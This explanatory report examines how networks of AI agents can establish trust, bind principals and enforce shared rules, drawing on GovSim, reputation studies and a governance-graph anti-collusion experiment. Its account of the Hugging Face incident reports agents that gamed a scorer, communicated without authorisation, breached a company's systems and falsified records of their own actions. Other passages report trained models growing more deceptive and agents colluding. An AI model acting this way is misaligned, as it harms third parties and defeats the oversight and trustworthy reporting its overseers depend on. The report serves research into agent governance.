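Hu and Rong sort the evidence one agent can have about another into six grounds of trust. Their comparison is conceptual and includes no experiments, but it makes clear that some kinds of evidence show little about future conduct.

| Ground | Example on Millgate | What it shows about future conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Brief, a signed credential or endorsement | An auditor certifies that the agent passed a test | The agent met a standard at the time, if the auditor is reliable |
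| Claim, a self-description | The agent's card states that it respects query limits | Almost nothing |
| Proof, verifiable evidence of actions or software | A signed log of the agent's queries | What it did or what software it runs, not what it will choose next |
| Stake, money at risk | The Lantern loses a deposit after a breach | The Lantern has a reason to prevent breaches, if detection is likely |
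| Reputation, feedback from others | Sellers rate the agent | It behaved well before, if the ratings are honest and the agent hasn't changed |
| Constraint, a technical limit | The server ignores queries over the limit | The agent can't do that one thing, whatever its disposition |

Hu and Rong conclude that no single ground is enough. They want requirements to rise with the potential harm. For example, Millgate might let an agent browse the catalogue with only its card, but require a credential for ordinary purchases and a deposit for very large ones.

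They also examined which grounds three protocols support: A2A; the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), for purchases by agents; and ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating agents on a blockchain. Each has since changed or works differently in practice from its design.

| Ground | A2A 1.0 | AP2 0.2 | ERC-8004 as deployed by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Optional, through certificates and recognised signers | Yes, through approvals signed by the user or a trusted provider | Optional, through outside credentials |
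| Claim | Yes, the agent card | Little, since verifiers rely on signed documents | Yes, the registration file |
| Proof | Of a signed card's origin and integrity | Of what the user authorised | Planned, but not deployed on the main networks |
| Stake | No | No | Left to separate validation systems |
| Reputation | No | No | Yes, but easy to manipulate |
| Constraint | Left to each organisation | Yes, spending conditions that verifiers check | Indirect, through programs on the blockchain |

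The A2A protocol leaves most of the work to whoever deploys it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents collaborate based on declared capabilities without having to reveal their plans or tools. This protects business secrets, but a counterparty can't inspect much.

AP2 has the strictest procedure of the three. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, argues that present payment systems assume a human at the checkout and offer little support for delegating authority to software. The current text, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, handles a purchase without a human in four steps:

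1. The user sees the conditions for the purchase on a screen that no language model controls, and approves them. The result is a signed "open mandate", which contains the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. The agent assembles an order, and the merchant signs the order's contents.
3. The agent signs a "closed mandate" for that specific order and presents both mandates.
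4. The merchant and the payment companies check the signatures and conditions with ordinary deterministic code, and return signed receipts.

If the Lantern's owner approves up to 40 crates of tomatoes, the merchant's software should reject an order for 400. But the mandate can't show that 40 crates were a sensible purchase, or that the agent didn't flood the stock-lookup service with requests while finding them. The system also applies only when both the business and the platform declare support for it, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a standard for online shopping.

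Ethereum's *ERC-8004* was the most ambitious of the three, with separate registries for identity, reputation and independent validation. It states that registration can't guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless, and it relies on the reputation and validation registries to help with that. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the three blockchains with the most activity up to 13 May 2026 and found no validation registry on any of them. Users had registered more than 170,000 agents, but only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and a live service address. Each identity is also a token that its owner can sell, so a buyer could acquire an agent with a good record and then change its software.

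### Binding commitments

Besides gathering evidence about an agent's disposition, a network can change what the agent or its principal stands to lose. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2025) includes commitment devices, which enforce commitments between agents, among the shared systems that agents need.

A deposit is the simplest example. Flooding Millgate's lookup service gains a restaurant 2, so if Millgate detects only one breach in ten, the Lantern's deposit must be more than 20 to make a breach unprofitable. Hu and Rong point out that a deposit is weak protection against an attacker willing to lose it, or against a single catastrophic act that the network detects too late. For breaches the principal can't foresee or prevent, a deposit can only encourage more care.

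Commitments can also be conditional. Suppose the ten restaurants are offered an agreement that takes effect only if all ten sign. Each then chooses between 0 and −7, the result when everyone floods the service, so each has good reason to sign. But one restaurant can block the agreement by refusing. If the agreement instead takes effect with eight signatures, the eight that sign get −2, which is still much better than −7, but the two that stay out get +1. ERC-8001 could record the acceptances, but it has no deposits, so Millgate would still have to make the promises binding by other means.

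### Fifty agents under fifty names

All of this assumes that each applicant has only one identity. In a Sybil attack, one attacker applies under many false identities, and each may pass every test. John Douceur, who gave the attack its name in 2002, showed that a network without a central authority to vouch for identities can't rule out such attacks except under unrealistic assumptions about everyone's computing resources.

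The attack can be cheap on ERC-8004. The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another wallet. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of a fake rating at about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. They flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as coordinated false identities. When they removed the suspect ratings, 16% of the rated agents on Ethereum and 87% of those on Base, another blockchain, had no valid feedback left. The flags are based on patterns of activity, so some may be wrong, but the share of flagged reviewers is too high for the scores to be much use.

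One remedy is to tie every agent to a principal and give allowances to principals instead of agents. The Lantern can then run fifty agents, but they share one query allowance, and a ban on the Lantern covers all of them. A cheat would need fifty companies to get fifty allowances. That may not stop a profitable attack where companies are cheap to form, so Millgate would have to find out who owns each company.

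Another approach is to limit each person to one credential. Steven Adler and colleagues proposed such "personhood credentials" in 2024. An issuer, such as a government, gives a credential to an applicant after checking that they are a real person who doesn't already have one. With suitable cryptography, the person can use a different pseudonym on each service, so services can't combine their records about that person, but Millgate would still recognise someone it had banned. The scheme doesn't stop people from lending or selling their credentials, and Millgate would not know whom to sue after a serious breach.

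Both remedies have drawbacks for honest users. If sellers can see that an enquiry comes from the Lantern, they can track its purchases and perhaps charge it more when it is running short. Millgate could withhold the name and show sellers only that the membership is valid, but its operator would then hold a valuable store of private data and have more power over members. People without official documents, or whose government won't issue the credential, may be unable to join at all.

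Deposits remove the need for documents, but they exclude people who can't afford them. If each registration requires a deposit of 20, someone registering fifty identities has to tie up 1,000, but a small honest restaurant also has to find 20. Hu and Rong would allow pseudonyms for low-risk activity. For riskier activity, they would require a legal entity or a pseudonym that still permits recourse. That seems a sensible compromise for Millgate, where reading the catalogue does little harm but selling food can make people ill.

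### When an agent's acceptance binds its principal

It is legally safest for the Lantern's owner, or an employee with authority, to sign the joining agreement. An agent's acceptance is also likely to bind the Lantern if the agent did what the Lantern set it up to do. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The law generally treats such software as a tool of the person who uses it, because software isn't a legal person and can't be an agent in the legal sense.

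Companies have had little success avoiding responsibility by blaming their software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The case supports holding companies responsible for their software, but it concerned misleading information given to a customer, so it did not decide when software can accept a network's rules.

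The law is less clear when an agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose the Lantern's agent accepts terms the owner never considered, which make the restaurant liable for other members' losses. If an employee had done this, a court could ask whether the Lantern had given Millgate reason to believe that the employee had authority. It isn't settled how far that reasoning extends to software. The United Nations' 2024 model law on automated contracting would prevent the other party from relying on an action if that party knew, or should have known, that the principal could not reasonably have expected it. Countries can choose whether to adopt the model law.

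Mistakes raise a related problem. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software, and upheld the trades. That approach suits a program that always responds to the same input in the same way, but it is much harder to apply to a language model that accepts a clause no programmer anticipated.

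A credential or mandate can help by recording what the Lantern authorised. Millgate's could state, for instance, that the agent may accept new query limits but no new liabilities. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols show only technical authorisation, not who bears legal responsibility for the agent or whether someone validly granted its authority. Blycha and colleagues propose their own legal registry as the remedy, so they have an interest in making the gap look large. The gap is still real, because AP2's mandates and receipts provide evidence of what the user approved, but the specification leaves others to resolve disputes and doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. If the Lantern's agent hired a second agent to negotiate with Okafor, AP2 would supply no standard chain of signatures from that agent back to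 the Lantern.

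## Do AI agents keep shared rules when nothing enforces them?

Suppose the Lantern has validly accepted Millgate's rules, but Millgate never checks whether the Lantern's agent follows them. The agent might exceed the limit of 200 queries an hour for any of four reasons.

| Cause of the breach | Example on Millgate | Experiment that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent didn't understand the rule | It reads the limit as 200 queries per supplier | Quiz the agent on the rule, or tell it exactly what the rule requires, and see whether the breaches stop |
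| The task outweighed the rule | It knows the limit but exceeds it to find cheaper tomatoes | Keep the rule the same and vary the gain from breaking it |
| The agent deliberately evaded the rule | It splits 400 queries between two accounts so that nobody notices | Vary whether the agent has reason to think anyone is watching |
| The agent abandoned the rule because others broke it | It keeps to the limit until rival agents flood the service | Keep the rule and the gain the same and vary what the other agents do |

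The distinction matters because clearer wording would fix a misunderstanding but would not stop an agent from hiding its queries.

Most of the evidence comes from simulations, and in many of them the agents have no written rule. They have to work out a sensible limit, agree on it and keep to it.

### Fishing a lake to extinction

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known of these simulations, to study how language-model agents manage a shared resource. Five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The catches then become public, and the agents can discuss them. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to 100 tons, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other versions use the same arithmetic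 for shepherds sharing a pasture and factories sharing a river.

If the stock is *h* and the agents catch *x* in total, the lake holds 2(*h* − *x*) the next month. The stock doesn't shrink as long as 2(*h* − *x*) ≥ *h*, which means *x* ≤ *h*/2. The five agents can therefore take 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 10 each, and end the year with 120 each. If they empty the lake in the first month, they average 20 each and get nothing more. Each agent still has a reason to cheat. If one takes 20 tons while the others take 10, it doubles its own catch that month, but all five share the loss when the lake starts the next month with 80 tons instead of 100.

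Each model played 15 runs, five in each version.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average survival in months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 (53%) | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 (47%) | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 of 15 (40%) | 6.6 |
| Qwen 110B | 3 of 15 (20%) | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 (7%) | 3.9 |
| Eight others, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B | None | 1.0 to 1.8 |

Much of this failure seems to come from misunderstanding. Piatti and colleagues gave the models four tests of 150 questions each, on topics such as how the stock changes and how much the group can safely take. Scores correlated strongly with survival, especially on a test in which each model chose a catch without talking to a group (R² = 0.92, where 1 is a perfect fit). No model chose a sustainable catch more than 30% of the time on that test. The correlation doesn't prove that poor reasoning about the lake caused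 the collapses, since stronger models tend to do better across many tasks.

Piatti and colleagues provide more direct evidence from an experiment in which they added a sentence to each agent's memory, stating that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. The sentence draws on what philosophers call universalization, which means judging an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it. Groups then survived four months longer on average, and each agent gained 29 more units. Piatti and colleagues present this as a benefit of moral reasoning, but the sentence also gave the agents the safe limit, so they no longer had to calculate it. Many agents evidently restrained themselves once they had the number. Finding out whether universalization itself helped would require testing it separately from the number.

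Discussion also reduced overuse, which rose by about 22% when Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly discussion for the four best models. In most conversations the agents agreed on a limit at or below the safe one, although nothing forced them to keep it. They rarely rebuked each other, and excuses and punishments together made up about 1% of their remarks. So the best models of 2024 could often make a rule and keep it without penalties, at least among copies of themselves.

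### Do newer models do better?

The models in the table are now more than two years old, and newer models can probably halve a number correctly. But an agent that understands the limit may still choose to exceed it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) summarises work on public-goods and coordination games and concludes that stronger reasoning doesn't reliably produce cooperation, and that capable models can fail even when they would lose nothing by coordinating. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites a finding by Piedrahita and colleagues that models built for reasoning take advantage of others' contributions more often.

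Researchers have also changed GovSim in ways that make new scores hard to compare with old ones. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes the discussion and the universalization sentence, so agents see only the stock and everyone's past catches. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the discussion and uses newer models such as GPT-4.1, but it studies how relationships among the agents affect their behavior.

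In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents wrote rules for their own fishery and could fine, tax or expel one another. When fish were plentiful, this self-government raised the share of runs in which the whole group survived by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the lake couldn't feed all five, which is a much harder test of a rule because someone has to starve rather than everyone catching less.

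### When other agents break the rule

Piatti and colleagues also tested whether a settled group could cope with a selfish member. Four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months. A fifth then joined, with no knowledge of the earlier months and instructions to maximise its own profit and disregard the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53% to 33%, and the average gain per agent from 66 to about 35. Gains also became much less equal. In one run that went well, the newcomer took a large catch at first but cut back after talking with the other four.

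The drop in survival was three groups out of 15, which could easily be chance. The test also doesn't show that the original four gave up their limit. Catches above the safe level rose from 10.8% to 15.7% of all catches, but the newcomer made about a fifth of the decisions after it arrived, so its own overfishing could account for the whole increase.

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of agents giving up. In the study, 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini played three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner got nothing. In another game, agents decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the investment game, one agent promised how it would divide the proceeds, received the money and could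 then break its promise.

Ren and colleagues compared ordinary agents, which remembered past encounters, with agents that also had a reputation system. Under this system, an agent wrote a short assessment of each partner, with a score from −1 to 1, and decided whether to deal with that partner again. It could also pass its opinion on as gossip. These are the cooperation rates in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs:

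| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reputation nor gossip | 9% | 19% | 17% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Both | 93% | 85% | 98% |

Half the agents in the prisoner's dilemma had instructions describing them as altruistic and cooperative. If those agents had kept cooperating, the cooperation rate would have stayed near 50% instead of falling to 9%. Unless they played far fewer games than the rest, they must have been defecting more than four-fifths of the time by the end. Their instructions hadn't changed, so they were most likely responding to partners who exploited them.

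With the full system, the self-interested half must have mostly cooperated too, or the others must have stopped dealing with them. Ren and colleagues got similar results in the prisoner's dilemma with Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The investment game is the closest of the three to Millgate, because one party relies on a promise that the other can break. Agents kept their promises when assessments of them could drive away future partners, but not when they only remembered earlier encounters.

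Losing partners is a mild sanction, so the high figures show how well light, informal enforcement can work. Only the ordinary agents had no enforcement, and they did badly. Conditions were also easier for the system than they would be in an open market, because every agent kept the same name throughout and nobody could buy fake ratings.

### When the task pays better than the rule

A seller on Millgate may train its agent to sell more. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how such training affects honesty. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. They told the models to stay true to the source material each time. GPT-4o mini then played an audience of 20 characters, who chose the version they preferred from two versions of each message.

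El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In one, a model learned from the messages that most of the audience preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. Neither method rewarded honesty or penalised dishonesty. Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on new material, and GPT-4o checked the messages for several kinds of harm. The results for text feedback include these:

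| Task and harm | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Flagged before training | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections: figures not in the source | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: figures not in the source | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media: figures not in the source | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
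| Social media: figures not in the source | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

El and Zou's abstract sounds more dramatic. For example, it reports a 14% rise in deceptive marketing alongside a 6.3% increase in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60% of messages, and it depends largely on one low reading among the three taken before training. The near-tripling for Qwen on social media is much more reliable because the repeated checks barely varied.

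The models also used more populist language in the election task after training. When El and Zou replaced the audience's life stories with demographic profiles, populism and misrepresentation still increased on average, but unsupported election figures did not. The commercial temptation seems real, since human participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%.

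This experiment isolates the task's influence fairly well. The instruction to be truthful stayed the same, and the untrained models mostly followed it, so misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation for the change. The models also learned from their own successful messages, not from watching a competitor get away with a lie. El and Zou can't tell whether a trained model weighs the rule and sets it aside, or has just learned a persuasive style that happens to include more specific claims. The difference hardly matters to a buyer misled about a crate of tomatoes, but it matters to Millgate because a reminder of the rule might work on a model that sets the rule aside and not on one that has just learned a style.

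Agents can put their task ahead of a shared rule even without being retrained. In a simulated market in *Institutional AI*, a written ban alone made no reliable difference to collusion.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and two of its staff wrote the report with a researcher from Redwood Research.

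OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. Mistakes in the test made some of their exercises impossible to solve. While looking for ways to cheat, agents noticed traces of one another in a shared store of software packages and turned part of it into a message board. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes agents communicating without authorisation and acting in ways that were misaligned with their assigned tasks.

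According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. So a goal derived from the task, getting a passing score, outweighed a boundary they had understood.

Some agents also tried to avoid detection. At least 20% of those in METR's sample showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% falsified parts of those records in small tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. They showed no interest in disguising the reasoning they wrote as they worked, which makes that reasoning more useful as evidence of their motives.

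Some agents may also have broken the rules because they saw others do it. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them joined the attack. But many agents had found the board because they were already trying to cheat, so the figure doesn't show that seeing other agents break the rules caused them to do the same. A fair test would compare these agents with similar ones that never saw the messages.

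The agents developed their own shared rules. They used signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid disrupting one another's work, and some risked failing their own exercises to get information for the rest. The arrangements sometimes broke down into conflict, but they supported large joint projects. More cooperative agents may not be safer, because agents that are good at keeping rules among themselves could also run a more effective cartel.

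The incident is weaker evidence about a market like Millgate. One company ran all the agents, and their task was to hack software. They didn't represent different principals, and no joining agreement governed how they dealt with each other. OpenAI had also meant to make contact between agents impossible, but the barrier failed, so this wasn't purely a case of rules without enforcement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs of similar behaviour, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the safeguards in its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe.

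METR's account has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long records, though they describe those tools as often unreliable. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse. Still, the records are strong evidence that capable agents can recognise a boundary and then cross it together in large numbers.

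### An experiment that could separate the causes

Researchers could test all four causes together in a copy of Millgate with simulated trades. They would begin with agents that can state the query limit and apply it correctly to examples, which largely rules out misunderstanding. They would then independently vary how much money extra queries save, whether the agent has reason to think that Millgate records its queries, and whether rival agents keep to the limit. Two settings for each would give eight versions of the market.

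If breaches rise with the savings, the agent is putting the task ahead of the rule. If they rise when the agent thinks nobody is recording, it is evading the rule, and attempts to hide queries would be further evidence of that. If they rise when rivals flood the service, the agent is abandoning the rule because others have. More than one effect could appear, and comparing the eight versions would show whether they reinforce each other. For instance, an agent might copy rivals' breaches only when the savings are large.

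The rivals should be simple scripts, so that they behave the same way in every run. The lookup service should stay equally fast throughout. Otherwise, an agent might send extra queries because the service slowed down rather than because others broke the rule. The GovSim newcomer test has a similar problem, since the newcomer's overfishing both set a bad example and left fewer fish for everyone.

The agent's beliefs about monitoring would be the hardest thing to control. As with Millgate's admission test, an agent that recognises the simulation may keep the limit in all eight versions.

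## How are the rules enforced, and does enforcement work?

Millgate can enforce a rule by making breaches impossible or by penalizing them. Researchers on normative multi-agent systems call built-in constraints "regimentation" and use "enforcement" only for monitoring and sanctions. Most networks need both, because software can check some rules in advance but not others.

### Which rules can be built in

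A constraint works when software can check, before an action takes effect, whether the rule allows it. For example, the lookup server only has to count an agent's queries and ignore any beyond 200 in an hour. The limit works equally well on agents that are careless, are malicious or have never read the rules, and nobody has to investigate afterwards.

A ban on deception can't work this way. Suppose Okafor's agent describes lettuce as "picked this morning". Whether that deceives the Lantern depends on when someone picked the lettuce, what information the agent had, and how buyers normally understand the phrase. Someone has to judge the statement, often after the lettuce arrives, when Millgate can only respond with a sanction.

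| Rule | Can software check it in advance? | Suitable enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| At most 200 queries an hour | Yes, by counting | The server ignores further queries |
| No order above the approved amount | Yes, by comparing two numbers | The platform rejects the order |
| Declare allergens | Only whether the seller filled in the field | A compulsory field, with sanctions for false entries |
| Do not deceive | No | Investigation and sanctions |
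| Do not fix prices | No, since each price may look normal by itself | Monitoring of the whole market, then sanctions |

However, a hard limit can also block queries sent for a good reason. A restaurant tracing a contaminated batch, for example, may need to send 300 in an hour. Reid and colleagues list pricing and rationing alongside quotas as ways to control the use of a shared resource. In the earlier example, each flood of queries costs the other nine restaurants 1 each. If Millgate charged that total of 9 for a flood, ordinary bargain-hunting would no longer be worth the price, but a restaurant with an emergency could still buy the extra queries.

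Market design can also make a breach harder without blocking it. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, give the example of sealed bids, which let a cartel member undercut the agreed price and win the contract before the others notice. In an open auction, the others can see the lower bid and punish the member immediately. Millgate could similarly delay publishing wholesalers' prices, although restaurants would then find it harder to compare them.

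### How large a penalty has to be

Let *g* be what a principal gains from a breach, and *F* the penalty. Let *p* be the chance that Millgate penalises an agent that broke the rule, and *q* the chance that it penalises an agent that kept it. On average, breaching is worth *g* − *pF*, and complying is worth −*qF*. Compliance pays when

−*qF* > *g* − *pF*, which means (*p* − *q*)*F* > *g*

A restaurant gains 2 by flooding the lookup service. If Millgate penalises 25% of breaches and wrongly penalises 5% of compliant agents, breaching raises the restaurant's expected penalty by 0.2*F*, where *F* is the size of the penalty. This increase must exceed 2 to deter the breach, so *F* must exceed 10. At exactly 10, the restaurant loses 0.5 on average whether it breaches or complies.

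| *p* | *q* | *F* must exceed | Average loss to a compliant restaurant at that penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 8 | 0 |
| 25% | 5% | 10 | 0.5 |
| 25% | 15% | 20 | 3 |
| 50% | 5% | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| 25% | 25% | No penalty is enough | – |

False accusations weaken deterrence because an agent that may be punished anyway has less to gain by following the rules. Millgate can compensate with a larger penalty, but honest members who are falsely accused will also receive it. If detection improves, Millgate can use a smaller penalty.

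*Institutional AI* uses a similar condition, *pS* ≥ Δπ, where *p* is the chance of detection over a whole monitoring window, *S* is the expected loss from sanctions, and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion per round. The condition has no term for false accusations. It also counts only one round's profit, but if agents profit from collusion for five rounds before the penalty arrives, the penalty has to outweigh the profit from all five.

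### Removal, copies and new identities

Removal from the market may be a small penalty, even though it looks like the most severe one, because a removed agent can return under a new identity. Let *V* be the value of continued membership to the Lantern, and *c* the cost of returning. After a removal, the Lantern can stay out and lose *V* or pay *c* and carry on, and it will choose the cheaper option, so removal costs it no more than *c*. If membership is worth 500 and a new identity costs 3, the ban is a penalty of 3, well below the 10 needed above. Fines are limited in a similar way, since a principal can abandon an account with an unpaid fine. Only a deposit that Millgate already holds can't be escaped like this. Millgate can raise *c* with the measures it would use against Sybil attacks, such as deposits and verified principals, or by making newcomers trade under low limits for a while.

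Software makes the problem worse because it is easy to copy and alter. Idowu and colleagues imagine a developer who tries to clear the record of a sanctioned "Model A" by replacing it with "Model A.1", a version with 1% of its parameters changed. No accepted standard determines when an altered agent becomes a new one. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) therefore argues that accountability must rest on identifiable people or organisations that operate agents, with records of what the agents did and which models they used.

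Millgate should keep separate records for the agent and its principal. If the Lantern replaces a faulty agent and the new one passes the admission test, there is no safety reason to keep the old agent's restrictions. But the fine and the record of past breaches should stay with the Lantern. If the Lantern runs five copies of the faulty agent, Millgate should restrict all five, even if only one has broken a rule so far.

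### Agents that don't remember and don't pay

A penalty deters an agent only if it affects whatever determines the agent's choices. This is easy to arrange for some software, such as pricing programs that learn by trial and error. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chica and colleagues added a penalty to such programs' learning rule whenever a program charged more than the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew, and approached zero when the penalty was large.

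A language-model agent usually doesn't learn this way while it works. Its underlying model stays the same, and it may keep no memory between sessions. Johnson (2026) points out in *Deliberative Curation* that an agent sanctioned in one round may not be aware of the sanction in the next. The agent also has no money of its own to lose. The network can remind it of the penalty in every prompt, but the reminder helps only if the model treats its principal's losses as a reason to change its behavior.

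Containment doesn't depend on the agent's memory or motives. Johnson proposes rate limits to slow down a harmful agent and suspension of its privileges to limit the damage it can do. Idowu and colleagues add closing communication channels, withdrawing tools and confining an agent to low-value trades with few counterparties. In each case, the network applies a built-in constraint to one agent as a sanction.

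The agent's principal, the Lantern, can remember past penalties and has a motive to avoid new ones, because it has money to lose. It can rewrite the agent's instructions, choose another model or switch the agent off. Millgate's joining agreement could impose strict liability, which would make the Lantern pay for its agent's breaches whether or not it was careless. Millgate can't easily find out how carefully the Lantern chose and tested its agent, and under strict liability it doesn't need to, because the Lantern itself weighs the cost of precautions against the expected fines.

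Idowu and colleagues warn that penalties can be unfair to organisations whose agents behave in ways nobody programmed. The objection is strongest where no reasonable precaution would have prevented the breach. A sensible compromise would make organisations compensate other members for their agents' breaches regardless of fault, but reserve punitive fines and removal for those that ignored warnings or failed to fix a known problem.

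Contractual liability is of little use against a company with no assets unless Millgate requires a deposit or insurance. It also doesn't automatically give rights to outsiders, such as diners who fall ill, so they may have to rely on ordinary law. Johnson cites the European Union's AI Act as making the organisation that deploys a system responsible for its behaviour. The Act does place duties on deployers, especially for high-risk systems, but it doesn't settle who must compensate whom.

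### The governance graph

*Institutional AI* combines public rules, automatic detection and escalating sanctions in what it calls a governance graph. The graph is a map of the standings an agent can have in a network and the permitted moves between them. The researchers built one to stop two simulated firms from dividing a market between them. It works as follows:

1. **Legal states.** Before trading begins, the institution publishes a machine-readable file, the manifest. It lists five possible states for a firm: Active, Warning, Fined, Suspended and Credited, which is a short period of rehabilitation.
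2. **Transitions.** The manifest also lists every permitted move between states. Each rule names who it applies to, what they must do, what triggers it and what follows. For example, a firm must choose its quantities independently, and evidence of collusion moves it from Active to Warning.
3. **Evidence.** A program called the Oracle checks public market data in every round. It looks for firms changing output in the same direction at once, outputs that remain unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. It applies fixed thresholds without using a language model, so an agent can't argue with it.
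4. **Decision.** If the evidence crosses a threshold, another program requests a transition. The Controller, which carries out transitions, first checks that the manifest permits the move from the firm's current state and that any waiting period has passed.
5. **Sanction.** A warning costs nothing. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of the firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and rise with repeated violations. A suspended firm can't produce anything for a fixed period, such as five rounds. The Controller records each decision in a log that allows additions but no changes.
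6. **Notice.** Each firm's next prompt states its standing, its rival's standing, any penalties and how to recover. The agent therefore doesn't have to remember them.
7. **Return to good standing.** Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm can return to Active through good behaviour. Two consecutive rounds of recovery also earn it a credit, which it can spend to lower its fine by one level. It gets no relief while one firm's dominance of a product remains above a set threshold.

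The theory paper behind the experiment, also titled *Institutional AI*, describes the aim as making compliance an agent's best response to its circumstances, whatever its internal goals. This is the same deterrence condition, with the rules, evidence and consequences published in advance.

### The Cournot experiment

The experiment used a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms sold the same two products, and each could make up to 100 units per round across both. Each firm had an agent with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The agents saw up to 30 rounds of market history and kept notes on their plans, but couldn't message each other.

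Lin and colleagues had earlier found that firms run by language models often divide such a market between them. Each firm might make about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other, giving it a near-monopoly in the first. In that study, each product was cheaper for one firm to make than for the other, so even independent competitors would specialise somewhat, splitting each product's sales roughly 64 to 36.

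The researchers tested three conditions. In the ungoverned condition, firms had no rule against collusion. In the prompt-only condition, a fixed text in each firm's prompt prohibited collusion, market division and artificial limits on output, and warned that the firm's decisions might be monitored. In the enforced condition, the governance graph was active. The researchers ran each condition 90 times, with 15 runs for each of six pairings of models. In three pairings, both firms used the same model (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash). In the other three, the firms used two different models from this group.

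The researchers scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion), based on how much one firm dominated each product and how much each firm specialised, compared with independent competition.

| Outcome | Ungoverned | Prompt-only | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
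| Market concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above the competitive level, for the more specialised firm | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The collusion score was 1.28 standard deviations lower (Cohen's *d*) in the enforced condition than in the ungoverned condition, and 1.21 lower than in the prompt-only condition. By convention, a *d* above 0.8 is large. Because runs with the same models are not fully independent, the researchers also treated each pairing as a single observation. The score fell in all six pairings, which gives a *p*-value of 0.031, the lowest possible in their test with six observations.

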